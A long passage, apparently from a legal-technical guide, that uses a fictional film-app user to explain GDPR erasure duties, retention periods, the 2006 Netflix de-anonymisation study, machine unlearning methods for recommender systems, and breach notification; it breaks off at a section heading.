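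While a company assesses a user's deletion request, it can restrict the use of her data, as the EDPB suggests for requests that take time to assess. It could flag her account so that the ranking and training software skips her data. Otherwise the next weekly training run would use the history she has just asked the company to delete.

The company has to search every place Marta's data went, including the interaction log, her derived interests, her embedding, the stored ranked lists, old training files, earlier versions of the model and her emails to customer service. One organisation in the joint investigation assumed that emails fell outside the right to deletion. Organisations in Sweden told their data protection authority that they struggled to find one person's data across many systems with no central search. In the training files, random codes replace the account numbers, so the company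 needs the list that connects the two. If it has deleted that list, Marta's rows are still there, but the company can't easily tell which ones are hers.

The company can delete her own embedding at once, though her influence on the film embeddings remains until the next retraining.

Deleting records from back-ups is harder, because the service needs back-ups to recover from ransomware and faults, and editing one can damage it. The EDPB accepts that changing back-ups isn't always advisable, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system they restore. Suppose the company keeps each nightly back-up for 30 days and deletes Marta's rows on 10 June. The last back-up that contains them dates from 9 June, and the company overwrites it on 9 July. If the servers fail on 20 June and the engineers restore the copy from 8 June, her whole history comes back.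 The company can prevent this by keeping a list of deleted account codes, provided that the restoring software checks it before the service starts again. The list is itself personal data, so it should hold only the code and the date, and the company can remove each entry once it has no back-ups left from before that deletion.

Whether 30 days counts as "undue delay" is unsettled. The EDPB has said it may issue guidance on this, after authorities found practices ranging from monthly overwriting to gradual deletion over long periods.

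Article 19 then requires the company to tell every recipient of the data about the deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Marta asks who the recipients are, the company has to tell her. The company can order the ranking vendor to delete its copy and confirm the deletion. If the vendor also uses her history for its own product, the company still has to notify it, but the vendor must decide for itself whether it has to delete the data. Some companies lose track of who receives their data. Several in Estonia told the authority that they used no outside firms to handle customer data, although their other answers showed that they did.

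Finally, the reply has to be accurate about what remains. It could read:

*On 10 June we deleted your viewing history, your ratings, your inferred interests and the numbers that represented your taste. Our ranking supplier has confirmed that it deleted its copy. Back-ups will contain your old records until 9 July, and we will not use them to choose films. We have to keep your payment records for our accounts until the end of 2032. If you disagree, you can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.*

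Many companies would omit the last two sentences. Most of those that answered in Estonia reported no refusals in three years, yet described laws and possible claims that made them keep data. The authority suspected that they didn't count justified refusals as refusals, and so might not have properly told customers about them. Article 12(4) requires a company that doesn't act on a request to explain why and to mention the right to complain and to go to court. A partial refusal needs the same explanation.

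### What the app's buttons leave behind

Most people who want their data deleted will look for a button before they write to anyone. The table shows what common controls could do in an app like this one, though the details depend on how its engineers built it.

| What Marta does | What she sees | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a film | The film disappears from her list | Everything, plus a new event recording that she hid it |
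| Clears her watch history | An empty history page | Her interests and embedding until the company recalculates them, her payments, and copies in training files and back-ups |
| Closes her account | She can no longer log in | Possibly the whole log, if the company only marks the account as closed |
| Makes an erasure request | A reply listing what the company deleted and kept | Data under an exception, back-ups until the company overwrites them, and a record of the request |

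Clearing the history can remove less than the table shows, because some software only hides the old rows and still uses them for ranking. A company that labels the button for this "Delete history" is misleading its users, and a user who presses it has arguably made an erasure request for those rows.

Slovenia's authority found a similar fault in the car-sharing company's app. Its "delete account" button only removed the app from the customer's phone. Without telling customers, the company kept their profiles in its database until the retention period ended, in effect refusing their deletion requests. The city bus service also kept data without telling passengers. If they had loaded a city card into its app and later had their app profile erased, the card data stayed in a separate store.

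The French authority inspected six companies and considered the difference between erasing data and closing an account the biggest issue in how they handled requests. The only general solution it saw was to find out what the person wants. Someone who closes a film account may be leaving for good, or may only want to stop paying for the summer and keep ten years of ratings. The screen for closing the account could offer a choice between deleting the data now and keeping it for a stated period.

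### Deletion without a request

Most of the 2 million users will never make a request about their data, but the storage limitation principle still requires the company to delete it eventually.

The CJEU applied a related principle, data minimisation, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta (C-446/21). He wanted Meta to stop using his data for personalised advertising, including data about his visits to other companies' websites. The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether a platform could use all the personal data it held to target advertising "without restriction as to time or type of data". On 4 October 2024 the CJEU held that it could not (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21*, 2024). Lewis Silkin's *Game changer CJEU rules on targeted advertising in Schrems v Meta* (2024) quotes the ruling that storing users' data for this purpose without a time limit is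 a disproportionate interference with their rights.

The Court set no maximum period, so the ruling only prohibits keeping data indefinitely and leaves companies to justify any shorter period. It also concerned advertising built on data from many sources, which is more intrusive than suggesting films from a customer's own rentals. But data minimisation applies to every purpose, and a recommendation service would find it hard to explain why it needs to keep histories indefinitely when advertisers may not. It is unclear whether a company may keep viewing history "for the life of the account". The user decides when that period ends, but an account can easily last twenty years. The company might be able to justify that period for a history page that Marta likes to consult, but would find it harder to justify for ranking.

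A workable retention schedule sets a period for each kind of data based on its purpose. In the film company's test, the last six months of events predicted rentals almost as well as 24 months did, so six months is the period it can best justify for ranking and training. Inferred interests need their own rule, because if the software never removes labels, one such as "probably a parent" will remain after the events that produced it are deleted. The Greek authority chose to question companies with loyalty schemes partly to find out how they delete inferred data.

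Accounting law, by contrast, sets a minimum period for keeping records. In a Finnish case, a private parking company refused to delete drivers' data, citing the Accounting Act and claims that it might bring in court. The authority ordered it to delete everything except the entries that it had to keep for its accounts. The company had to delete those entries six years after the end of the calendar year in which the financial year ended. The authority also fined the company €75,000, partly for other breaches, and a court in Helsinki reduced the fine to €70,000.

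Suppose the same accounting rule applied to the film company, whose financial year is the calendar year, and Marta rented *Stalker* on 14 March 2026. If she never made a request, her data would disappear as follows.

| Data | Retention rule | When the data about this rental go |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing events and the ranked lists she saw | Six months | 14 September 2026 |
| Derived interests and her embedding | Recalculated weekly from the events still in the log | First weekly run after 14 September 2026 |
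| Training files and old models | Four weeks after each training run | Mid-October 2026 |
| Back-ups | 30 days | 30 days after the company deletes the original |
| Payment record | Six years after the end of the year in which the financial year ended | End of 2032 |

The payment record should contain only what the company needs for its accounts, such as the date, amount and tax, and not viewing details, such as the fact that Marta stopped watching after twelve minutes. The company should move the record to a system that the recommendation software can't read, because the duty to keep accounts doesn't justify using the record to rank films. If 60 of the 7,200 events in her log are payments, accounting law covers less than 1% of the log.

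The EDPB describes an organisation that couldn't tell its retention periods apart and applied the longest one to everything. If the film company did the same, it would keep its record of every abandoned trailer for six years or more because of a tax rule about receipts. Dormant accounts need a limit too. After perhaps two years without a login, the company could send a warning email and then delete the account.

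### What 32 authorities found

The joint investigation ran through 2025, and the EDPB published the results in February 2026. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and 23 only gathered facts. Together they contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 answered.

Each authority chose which organisations to survey. Bulgaria and Poland wrote to thousands, while others contacted fewer than 20. Denmark picked online casinos, Estonia and Greece picked customer loyalty schemes, and the EU's own data protection supervisor surveyed the EU institutions. Some authorities allowed anonymous answers. Many organisations were free not to reply, and those that least respect the right to erasure had good reason not to. The public sector gave 431 of the answers and private companies gave 325. The results therefore can't show how most companies behave, let alone most recommendation services.

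Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance in their country as "average", and a few rated it "high". These ratings are based largely on what organisations said about themselves. Most organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year, so many were describing procedures they had never used. Those that received requests tended to reject either very few or more than half of them. Authorities that conducted formal investigations found the rejections justified overall, although one French company had ignored the requests it received.

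The EDPB identified seven recurring problems. Seventeen authorities reported missing, incomplete or outdated procedures for handling deletion requests, and thirteen reported that organisations told people too little about their right to deletion. More than a dozen found that organisations misapplied the exceptions or were unsure how they worked, and half of the responding authorities raised concerns about back-ups. The other three problems were poor staff training, badly chosen retention periods, and claims that data were anonymous when they weren't.

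The last of these, anonymisation, matters most to a recommendation service. Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting them so that they can keep the statistics, and the law allows this if the result really is anonymous. Some, however, had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. The French authority gives the example of a company that keeps a customer number on its tickets or bills, which prevents full anonymisation. All three Slovenian transport services deleted names and contact details but kept the journeys, and the Slovenian authority found that they could no longer link these to an identifiable person. A long viewing history is much harder to anonymise than these journey records.

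### Why removing the name is not enough

The best-known demonstration began on 2 October 2006, when Netflix offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm and released data for contestants. The file contained 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of Netflix's customers, with the date of each rating. Netflix had removed all identifying details. It told the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records in the data, because it had published only a sample and had altered some of the data.

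Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested that claim. They imagined someone who knows a few films that a subscriber has rated, with rough dates, perhaps from a chat at work. Their algorithm scores every record in the file by how well it matches this knowledge. Rare films count for more, so a film that 50 people have rated carries about three times the weight of one rated by 100,000. The algorithm accepts the best match only if its score is well ahead of the second best, which guards against naming the wrong person.

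Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of Netflix subscribers in the file, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Without dates, the algorithm could still identify 84% from six correct ratings out of eight if the films were outside the 500 most popular. The alterations Netflix had mentioned made little difference. The researchers found two acquaintances in the file, and at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

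These percentages come from simulations in which the researchers drew the "known" ratings from the file itself. They show how unusual each record is, not how many people a stranger could name. To connect records with real people, the researchers compared the file with public reviews on the film site IMDb. They used only a few dozen IMDb users, because the site's terms restricted automated collection, and found strong matches for two. They could not confirm the matches with Netflix, but for one of the two users the best-matching record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next, so a chance match is very unlikely. From one of the two matched records, they could guess at the person's politics and religion, which his public reviews had not revealed.

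Users would be easier to identify from the film app's log than from the Netflix data. Netflix published an average of 209 ratings per subscriber, dated to the day, while the app holds 7,200 events per user, timed to the minute. If the company answers Marta's request by deleting her name but keeping her events under a random code, a colleague who saw the rows and remembered three films she had talked about might well recognise her and learn the rest of her history.

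The company could make the events much safer by removing the codes that link one person's events, such as watching *Solaris* and watching *Stalker*. But collaborative filtering learns from those links, and without them the rows are nearly useless for recommendations. The company can instead keep totals, such as the number of people who watched both films in a given month, and leave out any that cover only a handful of viewers. These totals still support simple suggestions, and the company can delete Marta's own rows.

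## Removing a user's influence from a trained model

On 10 June the company deleted Marta's viewing history, her inferred interests and her embedding. But the app still ranks films with a model trained partly on her viewings. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Whether the company needs to do this depends on whether the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR applies to trained models.

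### Whether the right to erasure covers a model

The case for erasure is clearest for a user's own embedding, which is personal data. Article 17 has no exception for data stored inside a model. The embedding is also a single row of a table, so deleting it doesn't damage the rest of the model.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) helps determine whether the rest of the model contains personal data. In response to a question from Ireland's data protection authority, the board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, the numbers set during training. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities must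 assess each model separately and consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain such data.

Some models can't pass this test. One of the board's examples is a model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training. The film company likewise trains on Marta's viewings partly to predict what she will watch, whereas many models draw conclusions about people who were not in the training data. By the board's reasoning, the company's full model, with its 2 million user embeddings, is not anonymous.

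The film embeddings are harder to classify. Suppose, for simplicity, that training sets each film's list to the average of its viewers' lists. Only Marta, at (0.9, 0.1), and Ben, at (0.5, 0.5), have watched a certain documentary, so its list is (0.7, 0.3). If the company deletes Marta's list, anyone who has the other two can recover it by doubling the documentary's numbers and subtracting Ben's. For a film with 40,000 viewers, Marta's share of the average would be so small that the randomness of real training would hide it.

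The argument against erasure is that general parameters, such as an embedding that describes a film, record statistical relationships and do not contain anyone's data. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, cites a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection authority on large language models as an example of this argument. Article 17 also gives it some support, because it lets people have their data erased but does not mention the data's influence. Similarly, a shop that ordered more copies of *Stalker* because Marta bought one does not have to return them when it deletes her records.

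CERRE concludes that most models probably won't count as anonymous under the EDPB's test. For the film embeddings, though, the answer seems to depend on how many people watched the film. A popular film's embedding probably holds no personal data about Marta, but the embedding of a film with two viewers might. The company can avoid most of the problem by keeping rarely watched films out of collaborative training and ranking them by genre or director instead.

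No article of the GDPR explicitly requires companies to remove the influence of a user's data from trained models, and courts have yet to decide what Article 17 requires for such models. The Digital Omnibus proposal does not address the question either. Research on unlearning nevertheless often treats it as settled. For example, *Obliviate* (Prakash, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states that the GDPR requires companies to remove both a user's data and its influence on trained models.

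CERRE argues that retraining should be a very last resort because it can cost millions of dollars for the largest models. It distinguishes removal, which takes records out of the training data, from suppression, which keeps certain results from reaching users. It cites a precedent for accepting suppression, the CJEU's 2014 ruling that a search engine could comply by removing links from its results. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the report. The cost argument is reasonable for a large language model but weak for a film company that already retrains every week. The search-engine comparison is also imperfect, because the film company controls its own model, while a search engine can't delete someone else's web page.

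### Models trained on unlawfully collected data

Suppose the app had measured pauses without consent and the company had trained its model on them. According to the EDPB's opinion, the company's right to keep using the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it.

If the model still holds personal data and the company that trained it also uses it, the authority has to decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If another company uses the model, the authority should consider whether that company checked how the developer had obtained the data and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. This check should be more thorough for riskier uses.

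If the company makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use. The film company could therefore delete all the user embeddings, show that the film embeddings are anonymous and keep the benefit of data it should never have collected. It could still be fined for the collection. Velli (2024) points out that authorities can also impose temporary limits. According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, they can even order a company to delete the training data or the model.

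Regulators outside the EU have required companies to delete models built with personal data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models built with its users' photos. The company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The commission's 2022 settlement with the companies behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission, required them to destroy any algorithms derived from those data. In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored Kakao Pay customers. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million people without their consent.

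None of these models was a recommender system, and in each case the regulator objected to how a company had obtained, used or kept the data. But in Marta's case, the company lawfully trained on her rentals, and she later asked it to delete them. An order to destroy the whole model would be out of proportion to her request.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A definition of successful unlearning therefore has to compare the probabilities of getting different models. Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026), in *ERASE*, give the standard definitions. Let D be all the training data, F the records to remove and R the records that remain. A is the training procedure, and U is an unlearning procedure that starts from the model trained on everything. U is exact if, for every set T of possible models:

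P(A(R) ∈ T) = P(U(A(D), R, F) ∈ T)

For example, T could be all the models that put *Stalker* in Ben's top ten. If retraining without Marta's records has a 20% chance of producing such a model, exact unlearning must also have a 20% chance of producing one. The same must hold for every other set of models.

Approximate unlearning allows a margin, which two numbers, ε and δ, define. For every T, both of these must hold:

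P(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(U(A(D), R, F) ∈ T) + δ

P(U(A(D), R, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(R) ∈ T) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the chance after unlearning must lie between 18.0% and 22.2%. With ε = 3, it could lie anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the guarantee would be almost useless. If both numbers are zero, unlearning is exact. Most approximate methods have no proven values for ε and δ, so a company that uses one can't tell Marta how close it has come to removing her influence.

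### Full retraining and how long a request waits

Retraining from random values on the remaining records is exact by definition, and it needs no special software if the training file leaves out deleted accounts. The drawbacks are computing costs and delay. If requests arrive evenly through the week, they wait an average of 3.5 days for the next weekly run to start, then another day for it to finish.

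| How often the company retrains | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| Every week | 4.5 days | 8 days |
| Every 30 days | 16 days | 31 days |

Retraining every 30 days, as in the last row, could miss the legal deadline if Article 17 covers the model. Suppose Marta's request of 3 June arrives just after a run has started. The next run starts on 3 July and finishes on 4 July, a day after the company's one-month deadline. Weekly retraining meets the deadline easily. Daily retraining would cut the average wait by three days but use seven times as much computing, which is hard to justify for such slight traces.

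These intervals are realistic. In interviews for ERASE, senior team leaders at European companies with millions of users said deletions reach their models only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day. They also doubted existing unlearning methods were efficient enough to deploy. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2025) cites weekly retraining at Amazon Prime and monthly retraining at Tencent.

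The film company's reply to Marta should mention the wait before the model is replaced. It deleted her rows on 10 June, so it could add, "Your past viewing still has a slight effect on the model that ranks films for our customers. We will replace that model by 18 June." The old models the company keeps for four weeks still contain her embedding. If the engineers restore one, they have to remove deleted users' embeddings before the app uses it.

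Full retraining works only if the company really starts again, because updating last week's model with new events carries Marta's influence forward.

### Splitting the data into shards

Sharded retraining is meant to reduce the computation needed for exact removal. In one method, SISA, the company divides its data into parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete someone's records, it retrains only the models trained on them. RecEraser adapts this idea to recommender systems.

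Suppose the film company divides its 2 million users among 20 shards. Retraining one shard to handle a single request takes a twentieth of a day, or 72 minutes. But the company receives 100 requests a day, and each has a 95% chance of leaving a given shard unaffected. The expected number of shards affected is 20 × (1 − 0.95^100), or about 19.9. Sharding therefore saves almost no computing time if the company processes each day's requests together. Processing them one by one would take longer still, 120 hours of computing a day.

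More shards would reduce the amount of retraining. With 1,000 shards, 100 deletion requests would affect about 95 of them, or less than a tenth of the data. But each model would learn from only 2,000 people, and collaborative filtering depends on finding many people with similar tastes.

Published timings agree with this arithmetic. Prakash and colleagues tested both methods on about a million film ratings. SISA took 534 seconds to remove data and 504 to retrain fully, and RecEraser took 509 and 484. The researchers simulated simultaneous requests from 20% of users, which is bound to affect every shard, so the results are a poor guide to a service that receives one request a month. Betello, Purificato and colleagues (2026) found in *SURF* that RecEraser took 2 to 11 times as long as ordinary retraining. They removed items instead of users, and removing a popular film affects almost every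 shard because its viewers are spread across them.

### Estimating a user's influence and subtracting it

Influence-function methods calculate roughly how the parameters would have turned out without certain records. At the end of training, the pulls of all the records on each parameter balance. Without Marta's records they no longer do, and the parameters would settle somewhere else. The standard estimate is:

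new parameters ≈ old parameters + H⁻¹g

g is the gradient of the training error on the deleted records, which measures how strongly they pull on the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the total error rises as the parameters change. Prakash and colleagues derive this formula in a proof, but the theorem above it has a minus sign. Anyone implementing the method should check the sign, because the wrong one would fit the model more closely to the deleted data.

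Suppose a model has one parameter, which training sets to 5, the average of the ratings 2, 4 and 9, and the person who gave the 9 asks for deletion. If the training error for each rating is half the squared difference between the parameter and the rating, g is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 3, so the estimate is 5 − 4/3 = 3.67. Retraining would give 3, the average of 2 and 4. The method removes only two thirds of the influence because H still includes the deleted rating. The gap between the estimate and the retrained value would be negligible with 10,000 ratings. It is largest for films with few viewers, where one person's records matter most.

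For a large model, H is too big for any company to store, so every method approximates it. If the app's embeddings have 128 numbers each, the user table alone has 256 million parameters, and H would have about 65 quadrillion entries. SCIF, a method designed for recommender systems, updates only selected parameters, such as embeddings, and includes some of the remaining records in the calculation so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from them.

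Obliviate simplifies further by using statistics that the training software already keeps for each parameter. It stores the correction in a small add-on called an adapter, then adjusts the adapter so that deleted items rank below others while scores for a sample of the remaining data stay close to their old values. It was 6.5 to 49 times as fast as retraining. With a graph-based model on the film ratings, it took 24 seconds instead of 1,182.

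The accuracy results are less convincing. The researchers added fake interactions to the data and then tried to remove their effect. In one test on the film ratings, the top 20 recommendations from a model trained without the fakes included 20.23% of the films that users went on to choose. Adding the fakes cut this to 18.90%, and Obliviate raised it to 19.32%, recovering less than a third of the loss. Across six combinations of dataset and model, it recovered between 21% and 36% of the lost accuracy in five and overshot in the other. Either some effect of the fakes remained or the correction did damage elsewhere. The influence of Marta's real viewings is probably harder to separate, because they fit the pattern of her tastes and other people's, while the fakes involved items that the users seemed unlikely to want.

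### Resetting, adding noise and fine-tuning

Another group of methods deliberately damages the model and then repairs it by fine-tuning (brief training on some of the remaining data). These methods come from a 2023 competition on unlearning and are named after the teams that entered them. Fanchuan first trains the model to give evenly spread predictions for the deleted records. Kookmin resets a small share of the parameters to starting values, and Seif adds random noise. All three need much less computation than full retraining.

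The main weakness of these methods is in handling repeated requests, because each one damages the model again and the short repair may not restore it. Kookmin's developers got their best results by resetting 30% of the parameters for a single large request. When ERASE tested repeated requests, resetting that many ruined the model after only a few, so ERASE reset 0.01% instead.

### Subtracting scores instead of changing the model

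SURF leaves the original model unchanged. To remove an item, it finds the most similar item in the model, collects the histories that contain that similar item and trains a second model on them. Whenever the service ranks items, it subtracts 0.7 times the second model's scores from the original model's scores. If *Stalker* scores 0.80 in the original model and 0.90 in the second, its new score is 0.80 − 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.17. A film with scores of 0.50 and 0.10 gets a new score of 0.43 and now ranks above *Stalker*.

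Betello and colleagues report that SURF took between 4% and 90% as long as retraining, depending mainly on the dataset. Their abstract gives 2%, lower than any of SURF's results in their timing table. SURF saved the most time on the two datasets with the most users.

SURF could help a service that has to withdraw a film from its recommendations, but it does not suit Marta's request, because it removes items for everyone and she wants her own records gone. If the company adapted it to remove a person, it would have to train a second model on the records she asked it to delete, to cancel their effect in the first. Both SURF and Obliviate keep the original model unchanged, so the removal can be reversed, which their developers present as an advantage. For erasure it is a drawback, because a company that can restore Marta's influence at any time has not deleted it. With Obliviate, the company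 could at least merge the adapter into the model and destroy the original.

### How seven methods performed in ERASE

Many earlier tests removed a large share of the data at once. Lubitzsch and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that for the Dutch online shop Bol, which has over 13 million users, removing 5% would mean 650,000 people asking at the same time. ERASE, released in March 2026, tests small requests that arrive one after another. It covers seven unlearning algorithms, nine datasets and nine recommendation models. The models perform three tasks: collaborative filtering, predicting the next item in a visit, and predicting a customer's next shopping basket. ERASE leaves out RecEraser and similar methods because their running time depends on the size of the whole training set.

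In one scenario, users ask the service to forget sensitive items. For example, a person with an alcohol addiction may want past alcohol purchases removed. The service handles one user at a time, and the requests cover 0.01% of all interactions. The researchers mainly measure the share of these users who still have at least one sensitive item in their top 20 recommendations, and compare it with the share for a retrained model. In the other scenario, spammers have added fake interactions equal to 1% of the training data, and the service removes them in batches of 256 accounts.

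The table shows three of Lubitzsch and colleagues' tests. Accuracy is nDCG, a ranking score that is higher when the items people chose appear nearer the top of the list. The time for the retrained model is that of one full training run.

| Test | Measure | Retrained | SCIF | Kookmin | Seif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, sensitive items | Users still shown one | 0.06% | 0.98% | 0% | 0% |
| | Accuracy | 9.54 | 8.66 | 8.85 | 0.20 |
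| | Minutes per request | 111 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Groceries, sensitive items | Users still shown one | 37% | 82% | 75% | 60% |
| | Accuracy | 30.38 | 28.55 | 19.96 | 0.24 |
| | Minutes per request | 1,442 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Online shopping, spam | Accuracy | 42.27 | 42.27 | 33.94 | 0.04 |
| | Minutes per batch | 1,442 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.20 |

In the film test, which is closest to the example app, SCIF and Kookmin came fairly close to the retrained model within seconds. In the grocery test, SCIF kept most of the accuracy, but 82% of the users still saw a sensitive item, compared with 37% after retraining. In the spam test, SCIF matched retraining almost perfectly. Seif ruined the model in all three tests because its noise built up with each request.

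SCIF was the most consistent method across the benchmark. In most tests, at least one algorithm matched retraining, but none did so in every test. A company can only find out which one works on its own data by comparing the results with a retrained model, and once it has that model, it no longer needs unlearning for those requests. It could still use the comparison to choose a method for the following weeks.

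The results make unlearning look somewhat better than it is. The researchers limited every training run to one day, so some of the retrained models had probably not finished improving. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the models it produced were sometimes more accurate than the retrained ones for reasons unrelated to deletion. Some figures also look wrong. In one music test, SCIF, Kookmin and Seif all left exactly 12.40% of users with a sensitive item, although SCIF's model still worked well and Seif's had an accuracy of zero.

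Handling requests one at a time can make the model less accurate. In a smaller spam test, the model found 57.7% of the items that people chose next when SCIF removed accounts in batches of eight, but only 3.6% when SCIF removed them one by one. This suggests that the film company would do better to collect a day's 100 requests and process them together.

The researchers considered a method ready for use if it was at least 1,000 times as fast as retraining and within about 1% of retraining's effectiveness. For a model that takes a day to train, that means at most about 86 seconds per request. Most of the methods were too slow or not effective enough. With one model on the largest dataset, SCIF took 215 minutes per batch, which was only about four times as fast as retraining.

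Even perfect removal may not give users what they want. In the grocery test, 37% of the people who had asked the service to forget sensitive items still saw one after full retraining, and in a test on book reviews, 78% did. The model had learned from other customers that people with similar baskets buy such things. Someone trying to stop drinking needs a filter that blocks alcohol as well as the deletion of past purchases. The filter, a form of suppression in CERRE's sense, is the more useful remedy here.

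### Why no test yet proves that the influence is gone

Suppose the film company uses SCIF between training runs and a data protection authority asks for proof that it has removed Marta's influence. The company could compare its model's parameters or predictions with those of a model retrained without her data. A small difference would be some evidence of removal, but a large one wouldn't show that her influence remains, because two properly retrained models can also differ greatly. The definition of exact unlearning concerns the probabilities of all possible models, and the company has only one model to show. Estimating those probabilities would take many training runs, each lasting a day.

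The authority could instead try a membership inference attack, which is an attempt to work out whether someone's records were in the training data. If the attack succeeds, unlearning has failed, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

Lubitzsch and colleagues chose their sensitive-item measure partly because these tests are so inconclusive. The measure is easy to understand and relates to something users notice, but it covers only what appears on the screen. A company could score 0% by filtering alcohol out of the results without changing the model. Seif scored 0% in the film test because it had left the model barely able to make recommendations.

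Prakash and colleagues warn that imperfect unlearning may create a false sense of privacy, and they call for stronger ways to verify that unlearning has worked. For now, a company can show much more easily that it has removed a user's influence if it retrains the model from scratch. It can show the authority that the training file did not contain Marta's rows and that the run started from random values, without anyone having to interpret the numbers inside the model.

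## Detecting and reporting a data breach

An intruder can steal any records that a company has not yet deleted, and the company's own staff can lose them or send them to the wrong person. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the company to report most such breaches to its data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, but sets no deadline in hours.

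### What counts as a breach

A personal data breach is a security breach that causes personal data to be destroyed, lost, altered, disclosed or accessed, by accident or unlawfully. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) distinguish three types, and one incident can involve several. An intruder who copies the film app's interaction log causes a confidentiality breach. A faulty update that attaches Ben's ratings to Marta's account causes an integrity breach. An engineer who wipes the only copy of the ratings causes an availability breach, even if nobody outside the company has seen them.

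A temporary loss of access to personal data is also a breach. If an attack takes the app offline for an evening, the company probably does not have to report it, because the only harm to users is missing a film. Planned maintenance is not a breach. Ransomware needs closer assessment because, even if the company restores everything from a back-up within hours, the intruder may have copied the log before encrypting it.

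Not every unlawful disclosure is a breach of security. FNAC's app was designed to send data to its recommendation vendor, so the tracker rule suited that case much better than the breach duties would have.

### When the 72 hours begin

The company must report "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. In the EDPB's view, a company is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Suppose Marta forwards the company a scam email that mentions three films she rented last week. The company does not yet know whether anyone has broken in, and it is allowed a short time to investigate. The 72 hours, which include nights and weekends, begin when its engineers find traces of an intruder in the log. If the company leaves Marta's email unread, an authority can treat its failure to investigate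 as a failure to report.

It is less clear whose knowledge of a breach starts the notification period. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, objected that the board had not said whether it meant top management or any employee. He reported that staff at some companies put off telling senior managers in the mistaken belief that this postpones the deadline. The board did not change the passage.

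A Dutch decision suggests that this belief is risky. In December 2018 criminals tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into revealing their Booking.com logins, then used them to access the booking details of 4,109 people. A hotel alerted its contact at Booking.com in January, but the company's security team didn't hear about it until the end of the month. The Dutch data protection authority held that Booking.com should have known of the breach on 13 January 2019. The company reported it on 7 February, 22 days late, and the authority fined it €475,000.

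### What a vendor has to do

A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. It does not have to assess how serious the breach is, which is the controller's job. If the breach affects several clients, the processor must inform each of them. The GDPR sets no limit in hours for this notice, so the EDPB recommends a prompt first alert, with details to follow. The controller can write a limit into the contract, such as 24 hours. It can also authorise the processor to report to the supervisory authority on its behalf, but it remains legally responsible for the report.

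The board considers that a controller is, in principle, aware of a breach once its processor has told it. The Irish authority limited this rule, which seems to reward companies with slow vendors, in a case against Twitter. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected posts public. Twitter's American parent, which acted as processor for its Irish company, had recognised the problem by 3 January 2019 but did not bring in the Irish company's data protection officer until 7 January. The Irish company reported the breach the next day. The authority held that it should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, because a controller cannot excuse its own delay by blaming a breakdown in its processor's procedures. It fined the company €450,000 in December 2020, partly because the company had not documented the breach properly. An authority might be more lenient with the film company,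 which knows less about an outside vendor's affairs than Twitter's Irish company could have known about its parent's. It would still want to see that the company had arranged for its vendor to alert it quickly.

### Two thresholds and one record

The company has to report a breach to the authority unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. It has to tell the affected people only if a high risk is likely. The EDPB sees this higher threshold as a protection against notification fatigue, since people who receive frequent warnings soon stop reading them.

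Suppose an employee loses a laptop that holds a training file. If the file is strongly encrypted, the key is safe and the company has another copy, the company does not have to tell anyone. If someone later finds a flaw in the encryption software, the company has to assess the risk again and may have to report the loss. If the file is unencrypted and holds viewing events listed under random codes, the company should report the loss to the authority. If the file also contains names, the company should probably tell the users too.

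In all these cases, Article 33(5) requires the company to record the facts of the breach, its effects and what the company did about it. The authority can ask to see the record, so it makes sense to note the reason for not reporting as well. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the authority can fine it separately for the poor security that let the intruder in.

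### A breach at the analytics vendor

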